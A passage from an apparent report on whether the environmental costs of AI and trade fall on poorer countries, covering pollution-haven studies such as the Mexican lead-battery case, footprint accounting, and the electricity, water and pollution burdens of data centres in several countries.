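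Kenya shows how difficult these projects can be. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced an investment of about $1 billion that included a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria. The institute presented it as a reward for Kenya's clear geothermal rules. By June 2026 the project had run into problems with power supply, policy and public interest, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026).

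Data centres also create few permanent jobs. Syed and colleagues say an American development-finance agency's $300 million investment in African data centres created roughly 100 direct jobs. Their models suggest that sovereign AI could put heavy pressure on water and electricity in some countries. Those are domestic costs, though, unless the data centres mainly serve users abroad.

### Four disputed points

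The arguments about exclusion and extraction can both be true. A Congolese mining district can lose its clean water to the minerals trade and still have no access to the AI systems that the minerals help to build. The positions conflict more directly on four points, and which position is right may differ between mines, data centres and carbon dioxide emissions.

| Disputed point | AI repeats the older pattern | Costs stay near the benefits | Exclusion is the greater loss |
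|---|---|---|---|
| Did trade move pollution to poorer countries? | Yes, because they were too weak to refuse or to charge enough | Less than critics claim, and largely by agreement | Competition for data centres could move it there in future |
| Where does each cost of AI fall? | On mining regions and data workers abroad | Largely on the countries that host data centres and profit from AI | Only lightly on countries that host almost no computing |
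| Who gains? | A few companies and countries | Both sides of each sale, though perhaps unequally | Mainly countries that already have the computing and skills |
| Can law reach the costs? | Only if buyers and their governments have duties abroad | Yes, through the host country's own laws | Yes, if host countries demand common terms |

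## Whether rich countries moved their pollution abroad

*Globalization and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Brunel and Levinson, 2021) reports that American factories cut their air pollution by about a quarter between 1987 and 2001 while increasing their output by nearly as much. The factories may have become cleaner, or the United States may have stopped making the dirtiest goods and bought them from abroad, so that people living near foreign factories now breathe the pollution. Economists have been trying to separate these two explanations since the early 1990s, when the question became prominent during the debate over a free-trade agreement with Canada and Mexico.

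### Scale, mix and emissions per unit

A country's pollution depends on how much it produces, which industries produce it and how much each industry pollutes per dollar of output. Brunel and Levinson write this as P = V × Σ(θᵢ × zᵢ), where P is total pollution, V is total output, θᵢ is industry i's share of that output and zᵢ is its pollution per dollar of output. Economists call the effects of V, θᵢ and zᵢ scale, composition and technique, respectively.

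Suppose a country makes only steel and clothing. Changing one term at a time shows how much each contributes.

| | Steel output ($) | Clothing output ($) | Steel, kg per $ | Clothing, kg per $ | Total pollution (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 50 | 50 | 3 | 1 | 200 |
| Total output grows by half | 75 | 75 | 3 | 1 | 300 |
| Clothing takes a larger share | 50 | 100 | 3 | 1 | 250 |
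| Both industries halve their emissions per dollar | 50 | 100 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 125 |

Growth adds 100 kg, the change in the mix of industries removes 50 kg, and cleaner production removes 125 kg. If the country had moved its steelworks abroad and imported the steel, the effect would normally appear in the change of mix. But the mix also changes when people buy less steel and more clothing, so moving whole industries abroad could explain at most 50 kg of the reduction.

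Cleaner production accounts for most of the improvement in the American figures. Levinson (2007), in *Technology, International Trade, and Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing*, calculated that growth in net imports of polluting goods could explain at most about half of the reduction that came from the changing mix of goods. In the steel example, imports would account for at most 25 of the 175 kg that the two improvements removed. Researchers have found similar results for the European Union and Canada.

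Imports provide a second test, because moving dirty industries abroad should have increased those industries' share of American imports. *Offshoring Pollution* (Levinson 2010) found that from 1972 to 2001 imports instead shifted towards cleaner industries, and did so faster than American manufacturing. Levinson's 2023 review reached the same conclusion about the imports of rich countries.

### Balanced trade with a dirtier partner

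A country can import a cleaner mix of goods and still cause a lot of pollution abroad, because factories in poorer countries tend to emit more than similar factories in rich ones. Suppose a rich country and a poorer one sell each other $100 worth of the same kinds of goods each year. If factories emit 1 kg of pollution per dollar of goods in the rich country and 3 kg in the poorer one, making the exports causes 100 kg of pollution in the rich country and 300 kg in the poorer one. The poorer country gets 200 kg more pollution, even though trade is balanced and neither country specialises in dirty industries.

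If trade doubles in both directions, the gap grows to 400 kg. Levinson found that trade growth has widened the real gap in the same way, but considers it debatable whether this counts as "outsourcing pollution".

The doubt is reasonable because, without any trade, the poorer country would have to make the $100 of goods it now imports, which at 3 kg per dollar would cause the same 300 kg of pollution. By this comparison, trade did not cause the pollution. But if the country lost only its foreign customers and its export factories closed, it would have 300 kg less pollution but also less income. People who ask whether foreign demand "caused" the damage may have either comparison in mind.

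Actual differences between countries in emissions per dollar of output can be much larger than three to one. In *Globalization and the Environment*, Copeland, Shapiro and Taylor (2021) found that the dirtiest countries they studied emit at least 20 times as much per dollar as the cleanest. Income explains only part of this difference. Australia, for example, is about as rich as Japan but emits considerably more per dollar.

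### Whether stricter rules drive industries away

The 2023 review also concluded that research had not shown that environmental regulation causes outsourcing. This claim is stronger than the findings about imports, and some earlier work suggests otherwise. *Pollution Havens* (Feddersen 2013) lists four studies, two of them co-written by Levinson, in which stricter American rules increased American net imports.

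The results are compatible if environmental rules move some production but other forces influence trade much more. Brunel and Levinson consider differences in technology and in supplies of labour and capital far more important than environmental policy. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2004) found that pollution control makes up a small part of total costs in most industries. A manufacturer is unlikely to abandon a factory to save one or two per cent of its costs. But they also found that rules affect trade between industrialised and developing countries more than trade among industrialised ones, a difference that an average over all trade can hide.

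The effect of strict rules on other countries also depends on distance. Feddersen argues that a strict rule in Germany should affect Poland more than Peru, because Polish factories can reach German customers cheaply. In data for 49 countries, manufacturing grew more where producers had easy access to markets with strict environmental policies. Studies of only the country that tightened its rules cannot detect this.

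A pollution haven effect is therefore most likely to appear in an industry that is expensive to clean up and easy to move, in a country that borders the one that tightened its rules. Battery recycling in Mexico meets all three conditions.

### The lead standard and births in Mexico

Recyclers melt down old car batteries to recover the lead, which can escape as dust and fumes. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit for lead in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico kept its limit at 1.5. Filters and enclosed buildings can reduce the emissions, but one estimate put the cost of meeting the new standard at $9.6 million a year for 14 American plants.

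Tanaka and colleagues found that lead in the air fell by 44 per cent around the American plants that had exceeded the new limit, compared with plants that had already met it. Only 10 of the 15 American battery recyclers operating in 2007 were still open at the end of 2014. Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly constant from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014.

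Mexican recyclers expanded to handle them. Their value added, which is the value of their output minus the materials and services they bought, grew by 62 per cent between 2003 and 2008 and by 243 per cent over the next five years. Other Mexican metal industries grew by an average of 78 per cent in the first period and shrank slightly in the second, so a general boom in metals cannot explain the recyclers' growth after 2008.

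The researchers measured the effect on health by the share of babies who weighed less than 2.5 kg at birth. They compared the change in this share among mothers living within two miles of a plant with the change among mothers living two to four miles away, because a recession or a change in hospital care could also have affected birthweight. If low birthweight had risen by 3 percentage points near the plants and by 1 point farther out, they would have attributed the difference of 2 points to the plants. They also compared mothers near a plant only with mothers farther away who gave birth in the same hospital in the same year.

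Across all hospitals, the share of low-weight births near the plants rose by 2.0 percentage points from 9.5 per cent, or one additional low-weight baby in every 50 births. In hospitals run by the health ministry, which mainly serve poorer families without social security, the share rose by 4.8 points from 12.8 per cent. There was no statistically significant effect in private or other public hospitals.

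The method assumes that low birthweight would have followed similar trends in the two groups of mothers if the American rule had not changed. Low birthweight was not already rising near the plants before 2009, which supports this assumption. If some lead also reached the mothers farther away, the true effect would be larger than the estimate. A more serious problem is that nobody systematically measured lead in the air outside Mexico City, so the case against the plants rests on distance, timing and the known dangers of lead.

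The effect is larger than most studies of pollution and birthweight have found. An American study of new industrial plants found an increase of only 0.2 points among mothers living within a mile. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that their estimate is larger because battery recyclers emit unusually large amounts of an unusually toxic metal, and because mothers in health-ministry hospitals have little access to good care. Research on traffic exhaust near American toll plazas found effects about half as large, so Tanaka and colleagues' result is high but believable.

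Most of the damage fell on people who had not agreed to it and were not paid for it. The mothers had no say in the American standard or in the contracts between battery dealers and recyclers. But because the plants released the lead in Mexico, it did not legally count as transboundary harm, just as the dust from the sinter plant did not.

In 2020 the World Bank wrote that tighter rules and cheaper trade could have driven polluters to developing countries, but that "this has not happened." The battery case is a counterexample, though it does not show how often such moves occur. Used batteries and recycled lead are both fairly easy to transport, whereas many industries with high pollution-control costs are tied to large plants or local customers. The United States also had few choices of destination, because it has not ratified the international treaty on hazardous waste and had agreements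 to export such waste only to Canada and Mexico.

### Offshoring that looks like cleaner production

The battery trade appears in customs records because the whole dirty product crosses the border. Companies can also move just one dirty step of production abroad, and the usual method of splitting changes in pollution into scale, mix and technique can then give the wrong answer.

Suppose an American furniture factory sells $100 of furniture and emits 10 kg of toxic pollution, 8 kg of it from plating metal parts. The factory then closes its plating shop and buys plated parts from China. It still sells $100 of furniture, and statisticians still classify it as a furniture factory, but its emissions have fallen to 2 kg. This looks like an 80 per cent improvement in technique in the accounts, even though the factory has adopted no cleaner technology.

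Choi, Hyun and colleagues (2023) found evidence in *Trade Policy Uncertainty, Offshoring, and the Environment* that pollution moved abroad on a large scale. Until 2000, the US Congress voted every year on whether to keep low tariffs on Chinese goods. A company that moved work to China risked a sudden tariff increase if Congress voted against keeping them. In October 2000, Congress made the low tariffs permanent. The risk had been greater in some industries than in others, so the researchers could compare plants that gained a lot of certainty with plants that gained little.

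The study followed American plants from 1997 to 2017. Toxic emissions fell by 34 per cent more at plants in industries near the top of the range of tariff risk than at plants in industries near the bottom. The difference came mainly from lower emissions per unit of output, not from plant closures or lower production. The reductions were larger at plants more likely to have foreign suppliers and in counties with stricter air-pollution rules. After the vote, American manufacturers also set up more subsidiaries in China, but not in other countries, and the increase was largest among the heaviest polluters.

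A decision about tariffs set this off, so it was not a pure pollution haven effect. Environmental rules seem to have influenced which plants sent work abroad once it was safe to do so. The finished version of the research, *The cleanup of US manufacturing through pollution offshoring* (Choi, Hyun and colleagues, 2025), has the same main conclusion. *Outsourcing Climate Change* describes a similar pattern for carbon, in which American firms' own emissions fall and their suppliers' emissions rise when the firms import more.

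These findings weaken the earlier evidence that trade hardly mattered. Levinson's study of imports applied each industry's 1987 American emission rate, so it could detect a shift from importing clothing to importing steel, but not a shift towards dirtier tasks within the furniture industry. However, the 34 per cent figure comes from comparing plants with high and low exposure to the change. It is not the share of the American clean-up that came from offshoring, which could be much smaller. Choi and colleagues measured emissions at the American plants but not at the Chinese suppliers, so the amount of pollution that moved to China remains uncertain.

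### Multinational companies and carbon dioxide

*Exporting Pollution* uses data on multinational firms' carbon dioxide emissions in each country where they operate. Firms based in countries with strict environmental policies did more of their polluting in countries with weaker ones, mainly because policies at home became tighter. Lenient policies abroad did less to attract them. This is close to the definition of a pollution haven effect, and the data cover many more industries than the battery study.

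But the same firms emitted somewhat less carbon dioxide in total. If a company cuts 10 tonnes at home and adds 8 tonnes abroad, total emissions fall by 2 tonnes, which benefits the climate. If the pollutant were lead, the extra 8 tonnes would harm people near the foreign plant, and the cut at home would not help them. Governments worry about the 8 tonnes of carbon mainly because they offset most of the cut at home, and some have introduced charges on carbon-intensive imports.

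Aldaz-Carroll, an economist at the World Bank, writes that trade in general can reduce the world's greenhouse gas emissions and still worsen local air pollution in developing countries.

The United States has been a useful test of whether carbon-intensive industries move towards weak rules, because it regulated local air pollution early and strictly but had no national limits on greenhouse gases from manufacturing. Brunel and Levinson found that those emissions had fallen by only 12 per cent since 1990, although they had expected them to fall along with soot and sulphur. American manufacturing had not moved towards less carbon-intensive industries. The country had not become a haven for other countries' emitters either. Its exports were about as carbon-intensive as 30 years earlier, and its imports had become slightly more carbon-intensive, if they had changed at all.

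### Assigning pollution to the consumer

Footprint accounting assigns emissions to the country where the finished product is sold, not the countries where the factories are. Researchers trace the emissions using tables that record what each industry in each country buys from every other industry. For a car sold in France, they might add up emissions from a German assembly line, a Polish steelworks and a South African mine, and assign the total to France.

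Using this method, Copeland and colleagues calculated that between 22 and 35 per cent of the world's pollution from 1995 to 2009 came from making goods for international trade. Making the goods that rich countries imported released more carbon dioxide than making the goods they exported. The difference grew from about half a billion tonnes in 1995 to 1.5 billion in 2008, or from about 2.5 to 5.5 per cent of world emissions.

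That amount is substantial, but it explains only a small part of the growth in poorer countries' emissions. Between 1995 and 2009, carbon dioxide emissions from China and other low- and middle-income countries rose by about 6 billion tonnes, while rich countries' net imports of emissions rose by about 1 billion. Most of the growth came from production for use within those countries or for trade among them. The tables have little data on the poorest countries.

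Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Transboundary health impacts of transported global air pollution and international trade*, applied footprint accounting to deaths from fine particles, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs. They divided the world into 13 regions and estimated the pollution each emitted in 2007. They then used a trade model to assign this pollution to the region that consumed the goods, an atmospheric model to track where the particles went, and a health model to estimate the resulting deaths from heart disease, stroke, lung cancer and chronic lung disease.

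"Transboundary health impacts of transported global air pollution and international trade" estimated that fine particles caused 3.45 million early deaths in 2007. About 411,100 of these occurred in a different region from the one that emitted the pollution, and 762,400 were linked to goods made in one region and consumed in another. Consumption in western Europe and the United States was linked to more than 108,600 deaths in China, while pollution blown from China caused about 3,100 deaths in western Europe and the United States.

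Not all of the 762,400 deaths represent harm that rich countries sent to poor ones. The figure includes deaths from pollution emitted in making goods in the United States for Europeans. It also includes deaths from pollution caused by the victims' own region's imports, such as those of Japanese residents who breathed smoke from Chinese factories making goods for Japan. Of the deaths in China for which the researchers could identify a producer and consumer, more than three-quarters were linked to China's own consumption.

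Sub-Saharan Africa does not fit the usual pattern well. Producing the region's exports released more sulphur dioxide, a gas that forms fine particles, than producing its imports. But its imports were linked to more deaths than its exports, because many of the imported goods came from densely populated places such as China and India. A tonne of pollution does much less harm where few people live, which was also one of the arguments in the memo that Summers signed.

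### Two answers from the same trade

A footprint shows where the damage from a country's consumption occurs, but not what would have happened without the trade. If Europeans had bought fewer Chinese goods in 2007, some Chinese factories might have closed, while others might have sold their goods at home. Natural experiments, such as the change in the lead standard, can show what one decision caused, but only for the industry and places it affected. Footprints and natural experiments therefore rarely refute each other.

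Darwili and Schröder (2025), in *Which countries have offshored carbon dioxide emissions in net terms?*, propose a measure between the two. They take the emissions a country causes by making exports and subtract the emissions it avoids by importing. To estimate the avoided emissions, they assume the country would have made the imported goods with its own technology. The $100 trade between a rich country and a poorer one shows how much the choice matters.

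| Pollution in kg | Rich country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| Emitted at home to make exports | 100 | 300 |
| Emitted abroad to make its imports | 300 | 100 |
| Would have emitted at home to make the imported goods | 100 | 300 |
| Footprint balance: exports minus emissions abroad | −200 | +200 |
| Darwili and Schröder's balance: exports minus avoided emissions | 0 | 0 |

The footprint balance suggests that the rich country has moved 200 kg of pollution to its partner. On Darwili and Schröder's measure, trade has changed neither country's pollution. Their measure shows a gap only if a country imports dirtier or cleaner kinds of goods than it exports, or if it runs a trade deficit or surplus.

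They applied this measure to 45 countries between 1995 and 2018. The United States, the United Kingdom and India reduced their own emissions through trade. All three run trade deficits and have large service industries, so they import many goods that would have been dirty to make at home. China took on emissions for much of the period, but its balance was close to zero in both 1995 and 2018. The amounts were small compared with national emissions and had no reliable relationship with income. Richer countries were slightly more likely to take on emissions in 1995, but by 2007 this link was no longer statistically significant.

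This is good evidence against the claim that rich countries cut their carbon emissions mainly by moving them abroad. But the measure is designed to remove differences in technology, and those differences are much of what critics object to. It also works poorly where a country could not make what it imports. Japan has almost no oil or gas, so an estimate of what it would emit by extracting its own has little meaning. The sample also leaves out low-income countries, which include many of the places critics have in mind.

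The same disagreement affects measures of ecologically unequal exchange. Researchers can replace tonnes of carbon dioxide in the trade tables with tonnes of ore, hectares of land or hours of work, and calculate which countries receive more than they give. Copeland and colleagues note that such work has found large quantities of natural resources in traded goods, though it often covers only a single year.

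These totals measure net transfers between countries, but they don't establish whether a country gained or lost from trade. In the earlier copper example, one country exported copper that took 30 hours to produce and received a machine that took 10 hours, so an account of working time would record a net transfer of 20 hours. If the copper country could also have built the machine in 10 hours, it gave up 20 hours because of low wages. If it would have needed 40 hours to build the machine, trade saved it 10 hours, but the account would still record the same transfer.

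A large net flow of materials or labour to rich countries is therefore evidence of what those countries consume. To show that weak bargaining power set the terms, researchers would need to examine the contracts, wages and royalties.

### What AI would have to match

For AI to repeat the battery case, a rich country would have to tighten its environmental rules, and companies would have to respond by moving a polluting part of AI to a country with weaker ones. A researcher could check whether construction abroad jumped soon after the change, then compare health or water supplies near the new sites with those slightly farther away. The closest parallel would be if an American state strictly limited exhaust from data centres' generators and companies then built data centres in Mexico to serve the same American users. If the companies had gone to Mexico for cheap land, people near the generators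 would breathe the same exhaust, but the American rule would not be the cause.

Such a move could shift a lot of pollution. Electricity, gas and water supply had the highest carbon emissions per dollar of any industry in Copeland and colleagues' data, but countries traded only about 2 per cent of the industry's output. Data centres could in effect let countries trade much more electricity.

The pattern that Choi and colleagues found would be harder to detect. A technology company might report falling emissions per computation because it had shifted more polluting work to contractors, such as chip-makers that run on coal power. The company's own reports could be accurate and still omit this shift, so a researcher would also need its suppliers' emissions data.

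Companies have to dig where the ore is, so mines cannot follow the battery pattern, and the footprint is the better comparison for cobalt or copper. Showing that people in rich countries use AI equipment whose materials caused damage elsewhere would establish a footprint, but the same is true of almost any electronic product. A stronger case would show how much mining AI's demand added and whether the people living beside the mine were better or worse off as a result.

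## Where the electricity, water and air pollution of data centres fall

Unlike a mine, a data centre can be built almost anywhere with enough electricity and a fast network connection, so companies should be able to move computing to poorer countries fairly easily. The locations of the data centres they have built so far give a first indication of whether they are doing so.

### Most of the electricity use is in the United States and China

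The United Nations University report *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara et al., 2026) estimates that the world's data centres used 448 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 448 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2025, slightly less than France. About 93 TWh went to AI, and the rest to other services such as video streaming and online shopping.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) gives a higher 2025 total of 485 TWh in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and expects about 950 TWh in 2030. Its projections also imply a larger share for AI. According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), consumption will triple in AI-focused data centres between 2025 and 2030 and grow by 40 per cent in conventional ones. Together with the two totals, these growth rates imply that AI-focused centres already used roughly 170 TWh in 2025. Part of the difference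 between the estimates may come from definitions, since a data centre designed for AI can do other work too. The IEA wants technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically, which would help explain the difference.

*Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives the IEA's earlier estimates by region. The estimates cover all data centres, not only those for AI, and the listed regions leave out a few countries.

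| Region | Electricity in 2024 (TWh) | Share of world total | Forecast for 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 183 | 44% | 426 |
| China | 102 | 25% | 277 |
| Europe | 68 | 16% | 113 |
| East Asia and Pacific without China | 48 | 12% | 101 |
| Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 4.6 | 1% | 9.2 |
| World | 416 | 100% | 946 |

The United States and China account for nearly four-fifths of the expected growth in data centres' electricity use. Aczel and colleagues list more than 4,000 sites in the United States, nearly half of the world total, and about 500 each in Germany and the United Kingdom. They list fewer in China, although its data centres use more electricity than all of Europe's.

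AI computing is even more concentrated. Only 32 countries have data centres with specialised AI chips, and the United States and China have over 90 per cent of the capacity. The Tony Blair Institute's lower figure of nearly half comes from counting cloud regions regardless of their size.

Construction is following the same pattern. The IEA counted 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States. Its *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* attributes about half of the growth in American electricity use in 2025 to data centres. Building in poorer countries is growing from a low base. Aykut and colleagues report that investment in data centres outside high-income countries rose from about $6 billion in 2015 to a peak of about $31 billion in 2024. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment from foreign companies. These totals include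 some projects that have only been announced, which companies may delay or abandon.

### How the United Nations University calculates footprints

Aczel and colleagues multiplied electricity use by the average carbon dioxide emitted and water and land used per kilowatt-hour, rather than measuring emissions at individual data centres. Their world average is about 422 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Indonesia's average is 62 per cent above that because the country burns a lot of coal, while the American average is 18 per cent below the world figure. Switzerland, which relies on nuclear and hydroelectric power, averages only 37 grams.

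Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts all year. It uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, and its emissions depend on where it gets them.

| Location | CO2 per kilowatt-hour (grams) | CO2 per year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 683 | 600,000 |
| World average | 422 | 370,000 |
| United States | 346 | 300,000 |
| Brazil | 97 | 85,000 |
| Switzerland | 37 | 32,000 |

Running the same computers for the same work causes over 18 times as many carbon emissions in Indonesia as in Switzerland. But places with lower emissions can use more water. Brazil generates most of its electricity from dams, whose reservoirs lose water to evaporation, so each kilowatt-hour there has nearly three times the world average water footprint. A 100-megawatt data centre would account for about 26 billion litres of water a year in Brazil and at most 5 billion in the United States.

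National averages can misrepresent the emissions from a particular site. The extra emissions from a new data centre exceed the average if it causes a coal plant to run for longer, but may be lower if its owner pays for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built. According to the IEA, data-centre companies have signed contracts for renewable power equal to almost half of the sector's consumption. But Aykut and colleagues note that data centres tend to be in areas with less renewable power than their country's average.

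The global totals are even rougher, because Aczel and colleagues apply world average factors to all data-centre electricity. This makes little difference for carbon, because China's electricity is dirtier than average and America's is cleaner. Weighted by their data centres' consumption, the two average only about 4 per cent below the world figure. But the method probably overstates water use, because America's water footprint per kilowatt-hour is at least 43 per cent below the world average.

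### Water from a reservoir and water from a town

Aczel and colleagues estimate that producing electricity for data centres in 2025 took 4.5 trillion litres of water. That is about 20 times the 222 billion litres that data centres consumed that year, according to an estimate by the consultancy Rystad Energy reported in *Data centre water consumption could triple to 644 billion litres by 2030* (Das, 2026). The larger estimate includes water used at power stations and reservoirs, which may be hundreds of kilometres from the computers.

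The smaller number matters more to someone living near a data centre. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (Farid, Towkee and Nasreen, 2026) cites research finding that data centres get about 97 per cent of their water from municipal drinking-water systems. Evaporation from a reservoir in another province may harm farmers there, but it does not draw on the same local supply. Comparing the 4.5 trillion litres with household needs in Africa, as Aczel and colleagues do, shows how large the number is but not who goes without water.

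Water scarcity also varies by month and place. *A quarter of all data centres are now in water-stressed areas* (Rosa and Sangiorgio, 2026) compares the water available each month with the amount people consumed in the regions where 9,347 data centres are located. A quarter of the centres were in regions with at least one month of scarcity a year, and 15 per cent were in regions with five months or more. Stored water can cover a dry month, but longer shortages usually mean drawing down rivers and groundwater.

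Some of these regions are in rich countries. Farid and colleagues cite an estimate that the West and Southwest of the United States have about 20 per cent of the country's servers but about 70 per cent of the industry's scarcity-adjusted water footprint. Brazil's electricity has a large water footprint, but according to S&P Global, only 8 per cent of its data centres are in areas of high water stress.

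### Disputes in Chile, Mexico, India and South Africa

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) reports on a dispute over Google's planned data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, in which Chile's Second Environmental Court required the project's assessment to take climate effects into account. This could change the result because the region is already short of water, and an assessment based on past rainfall may approve more pumping than the area can support in future.

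The ruling is evidence that a host country can enforce its own law against a foreign company, as economists who defend trade would hope. It depended on a working court and a rule requiring an environmental assessment. Where a country lacks either, residents may have to rely on protest, as in Uruguay. The new design there saved water but needed more electricity. Health Policy Watch's *AI Energy and Water Consumption Compounds Climate and Pollution Crises* describes the same trade-off for closed cooling systems generally. Residents keep their water, but if the extra electricity comes from fossil fuels, people near the power station breathe more pollution and the climate damage spreads worldwide.

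In Querétaro, the centre of Mexico's data-centre industry, a long drought has sharply reduced the El Centenario reservoir. Aczel and colleagues point out that data centres are expanding there while residents already face water shortages. That is a reason to worry about new demand, but researchers would need to compare data centres' water use with that of farms, homes and other industries before concluding that data centres emptied the reservoir.

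Figures for India show how poor the information on water use can be. Syed and colleagues write that 271 data centres there consumed roughly 150 billion litres of water in 2024, and that this could double by 2030. The 2024 figure is two-thirds of Rystad's estimate for the whole world in 2025, though India's centres are only about 3 per cent of those that Rosa and Sangiorgio mapped. The Indian figure may include water used to generate electricity, or one of the estimates may be badly wrong. Neither estimate is detailed enough to show people who share a river basin with these data centres how much water the centres take from it.

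Electricity is the larger concern in South Africa. A planned 400-megawatt data centre near eManzimtoti could use the equivalent of 25 per cent of Durban's municipal electricity demand, according to Daily Maverick (2026), and four planned in Cape Town could need 34 per cent of that city's supply. Aykut and colleagues warn that large data centres on weak grids can bring more frequent power cuts and higher bills for everyone else.

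Some governments make data centres pay for such costs. Texas requires large electricity users to share the expense of expanding the grid, and Oregon has a separate tariff meant to protect household customers. Whether a data centre pays for its external costs can therefore depend on where it is built. Chatham House's *AI’s environmental footprint is growing in developing and emerging economies* (2026) argues that environmental governance is not keeping up with construction, and that governments urgently need clearer rules on water use. These rules would be most useful if they required operators to publish metered use for each site, because averages can hide the strain on a particular river or town.

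### Burdens in rich countries

Ireland's electricity supply has come under some of the strongest pressure from data centres. Aczel and colleagues report that they used 21 per cent of the country's metered electricity in 2023, up from 5 per cent in 2015, and more than all urban households combined. The grid operator has paused approvals for new connections around Dublin until 2028. Irish users are unlikely to need all this computing, so Ireland probably bears the local burden of computing done for people abroad. However, it is a rich country and could refuse new projects.

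Microsoft's data centres at Middenmeer in the Netherlands used about 84 million litres of water in 2021, a year of severe drought, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million. Local farmers have opposed them ever since. *Data centres cooling drives heatwave demand* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Environment Agency studied metered use at about 200 data centres in England and found a clear summer peak. Demand is therefore highest when water is scarcest in London and the south-east, which a yearly total would not show.

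Much of the air pollution also stays in the United States. American developers who face long waits for a grid connection are planning gas-fired power stations beside their data centres. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such capacity worldwide by 2030, most of it in the United States, though only about a fifth of the American projects had begun clearing land or building. Demand from data centres can also keep old plants open. Aczel and colleagues report that the coal-fired Clover power station in Virginia was due to close, but its owners now plan to run it until 2045 as demand from AI grows.

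China is moving some of the burden within its own borders through its "Eastern Data Western Computing" project, which shifts energy-intensive computing from the richer east to western provinces with cheaper power. This resembles the older pattern of exporting environmental damage from one country to another, except that the government in Beijing can tax the east to compensate the west, a power no government has over both California and Chile.

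Data centres in countries with unreliable grids may cause worse local pollution per hour of computing, because they run diesel generators when the power fails. Syed and colleagues say these generators can emit two to three times as much carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour as the dirtiest national grids. Diesel exhaust also harms people nearby. Companies rarely include the generators in the emissions they report for a site.

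### A hypothetical national AI project

Syed and colleagues modelled how much electricity and water a small, hypothetical sovereign AI project would use in the United Arab Emirates, Bangladesh, India and Kenya. Their estimates are rough because they rely mostly on national averages rather than measurements from real sites. Each project has 1,024 AI chips and draws about 2.35 megawatts, less than 1 per cent of the figure for the planned data centre near Durban. To estimate water use, the researchers assumed evaporative cooling.

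| Location | Water per year (million litres) | CO2 per year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 34.3 | 9,624 |
| Bangladesh | 32.0 | 14,330 |
| India | 22.9 | 13,795 |
| Kenya | 13.7 | 1,964 |

Kenya does well because its electricity is mostly renewable. In the Emirates, which get much of their drinking water from desalination, the cooling method matters more than the location. Submerging the chips in a cooling liquid would reduce water use there to 0.57 million litres. Bangladesh has more water on average, but over a fifth of its land floods in a typical year, and its AI policy does not address where data centres should go.

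If Bangladesh rented the same computing from Sweden, emissions would fall to 412 tonnes, about a thirty-fifth of the domestic figure. Sweden would then bear the local environmental burden of serving a much poorer country. Sharing data centres across borders can therefore cut emissions while moving local burdens to a richer country, whereas the usual accusation is that rich countries move them to poorer ones. But Bangladesh would lose some control over the service.

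### Whether weak rules attract data centres

Critics suspect that companies look for places with little regulatory scrutiny. Besides the tax breaks the Tony Blair Institute described, many developing economies offer fast environmental permits, according to an opinion article in the Oman Observer. Such offers show what governments believe companies want, but not whether the offers changed any company's decision.

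Aykut and colleagues find that data centres in emerging markets concentrate in places with reliable electricity, good fibre connections, available land and finance. Companies also want nearby customers and predictable rules. Strict rules can be more predictable than weak ones that officials apply as they please. Easier permits may still help attract data centres, and Malaysia's Digital Investment Office, for example, exists partly to speed up permits.

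North American companies announced $426 billion of data-centre projects outside their home countries between 2016 and September 2025. Of this, $199 billion was for western Europe, $133 billion for East Asia and the Pacific, $35 billion for Latin America and $13 billion for Africa. Western Europe's position as the largest destination suggests that weak rules are not the main attraction, since the European Union requires data centres to report their water use.

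Rules may still have an effect, because Western Europe also has rich customers and good networks, which could outweigh the cost of its rules. A better test would compare places, most obviously neighbouring countries, with similar power and connections but different rules, as Feddersen's work on manufacturing suggests.

Singapore and Malaysia come close to such a case. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, mainly because they used so much land and electricity, and reopened applications on strict terms in 2022. Developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. As with the battery recyclers, a restriction in a rich country seems to have sent some of the industry to its poorer neighbour. But Johor also had cheap land and available power, and Singapore's shortage of both would have pushed some projects out even without the restriction. A study would need to separate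 these causes to show a pollution haven effect.

Aykut and colleagues cite a projection that emissions from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia will increase severalfold by 2030, because both countries still rely mainly on fossil fuels. In Malaysia, Suppiah calls for stronger rules in *Power, water, oversight* (2026). Others there think refusing data centres would be worse. Teo Yen Hua, an adviser to a regional water conference, argues in The Star's *Managing data centre’s growing thirst for water* (2026) that a country without its own data centres will have to depend on others and face cybersecurity problems.

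### Whom data centres in poorer countries serve

Whether a data centre's local damage counts as exported depends largely on where its users are. Companies seldom publish this, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

Judging by electricity use, the poorest regions are unlikely to do much computing for other countries. Data centres in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa used about 4.6 TWh in 2024, or roughly 2 kilowatt-hours per person, compared with about 540 per person in the United States. People in these regions must therefore get much of their online service from data centres elsewhere. On balance, the local harm from their computing probably falls on richer countries, though the amount is small because they use so much less computing. This comparison does not include the climate damage they suffer.

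A regional balance can still hide individual sites that mainly serve foreigners. The work a data centre does suggests whom it serves. Users notice delays when a chatbot answers from another continent, and some countries require companies to store data locally. Both are reasons to put data centres near their customers. No user is waiting while a model is trained, so training can take place wherever power is cheap. A large training site in a country with few AI companies would therefore resemble the sinter plant in Mindanao much more than a centre that handles local bank records would.

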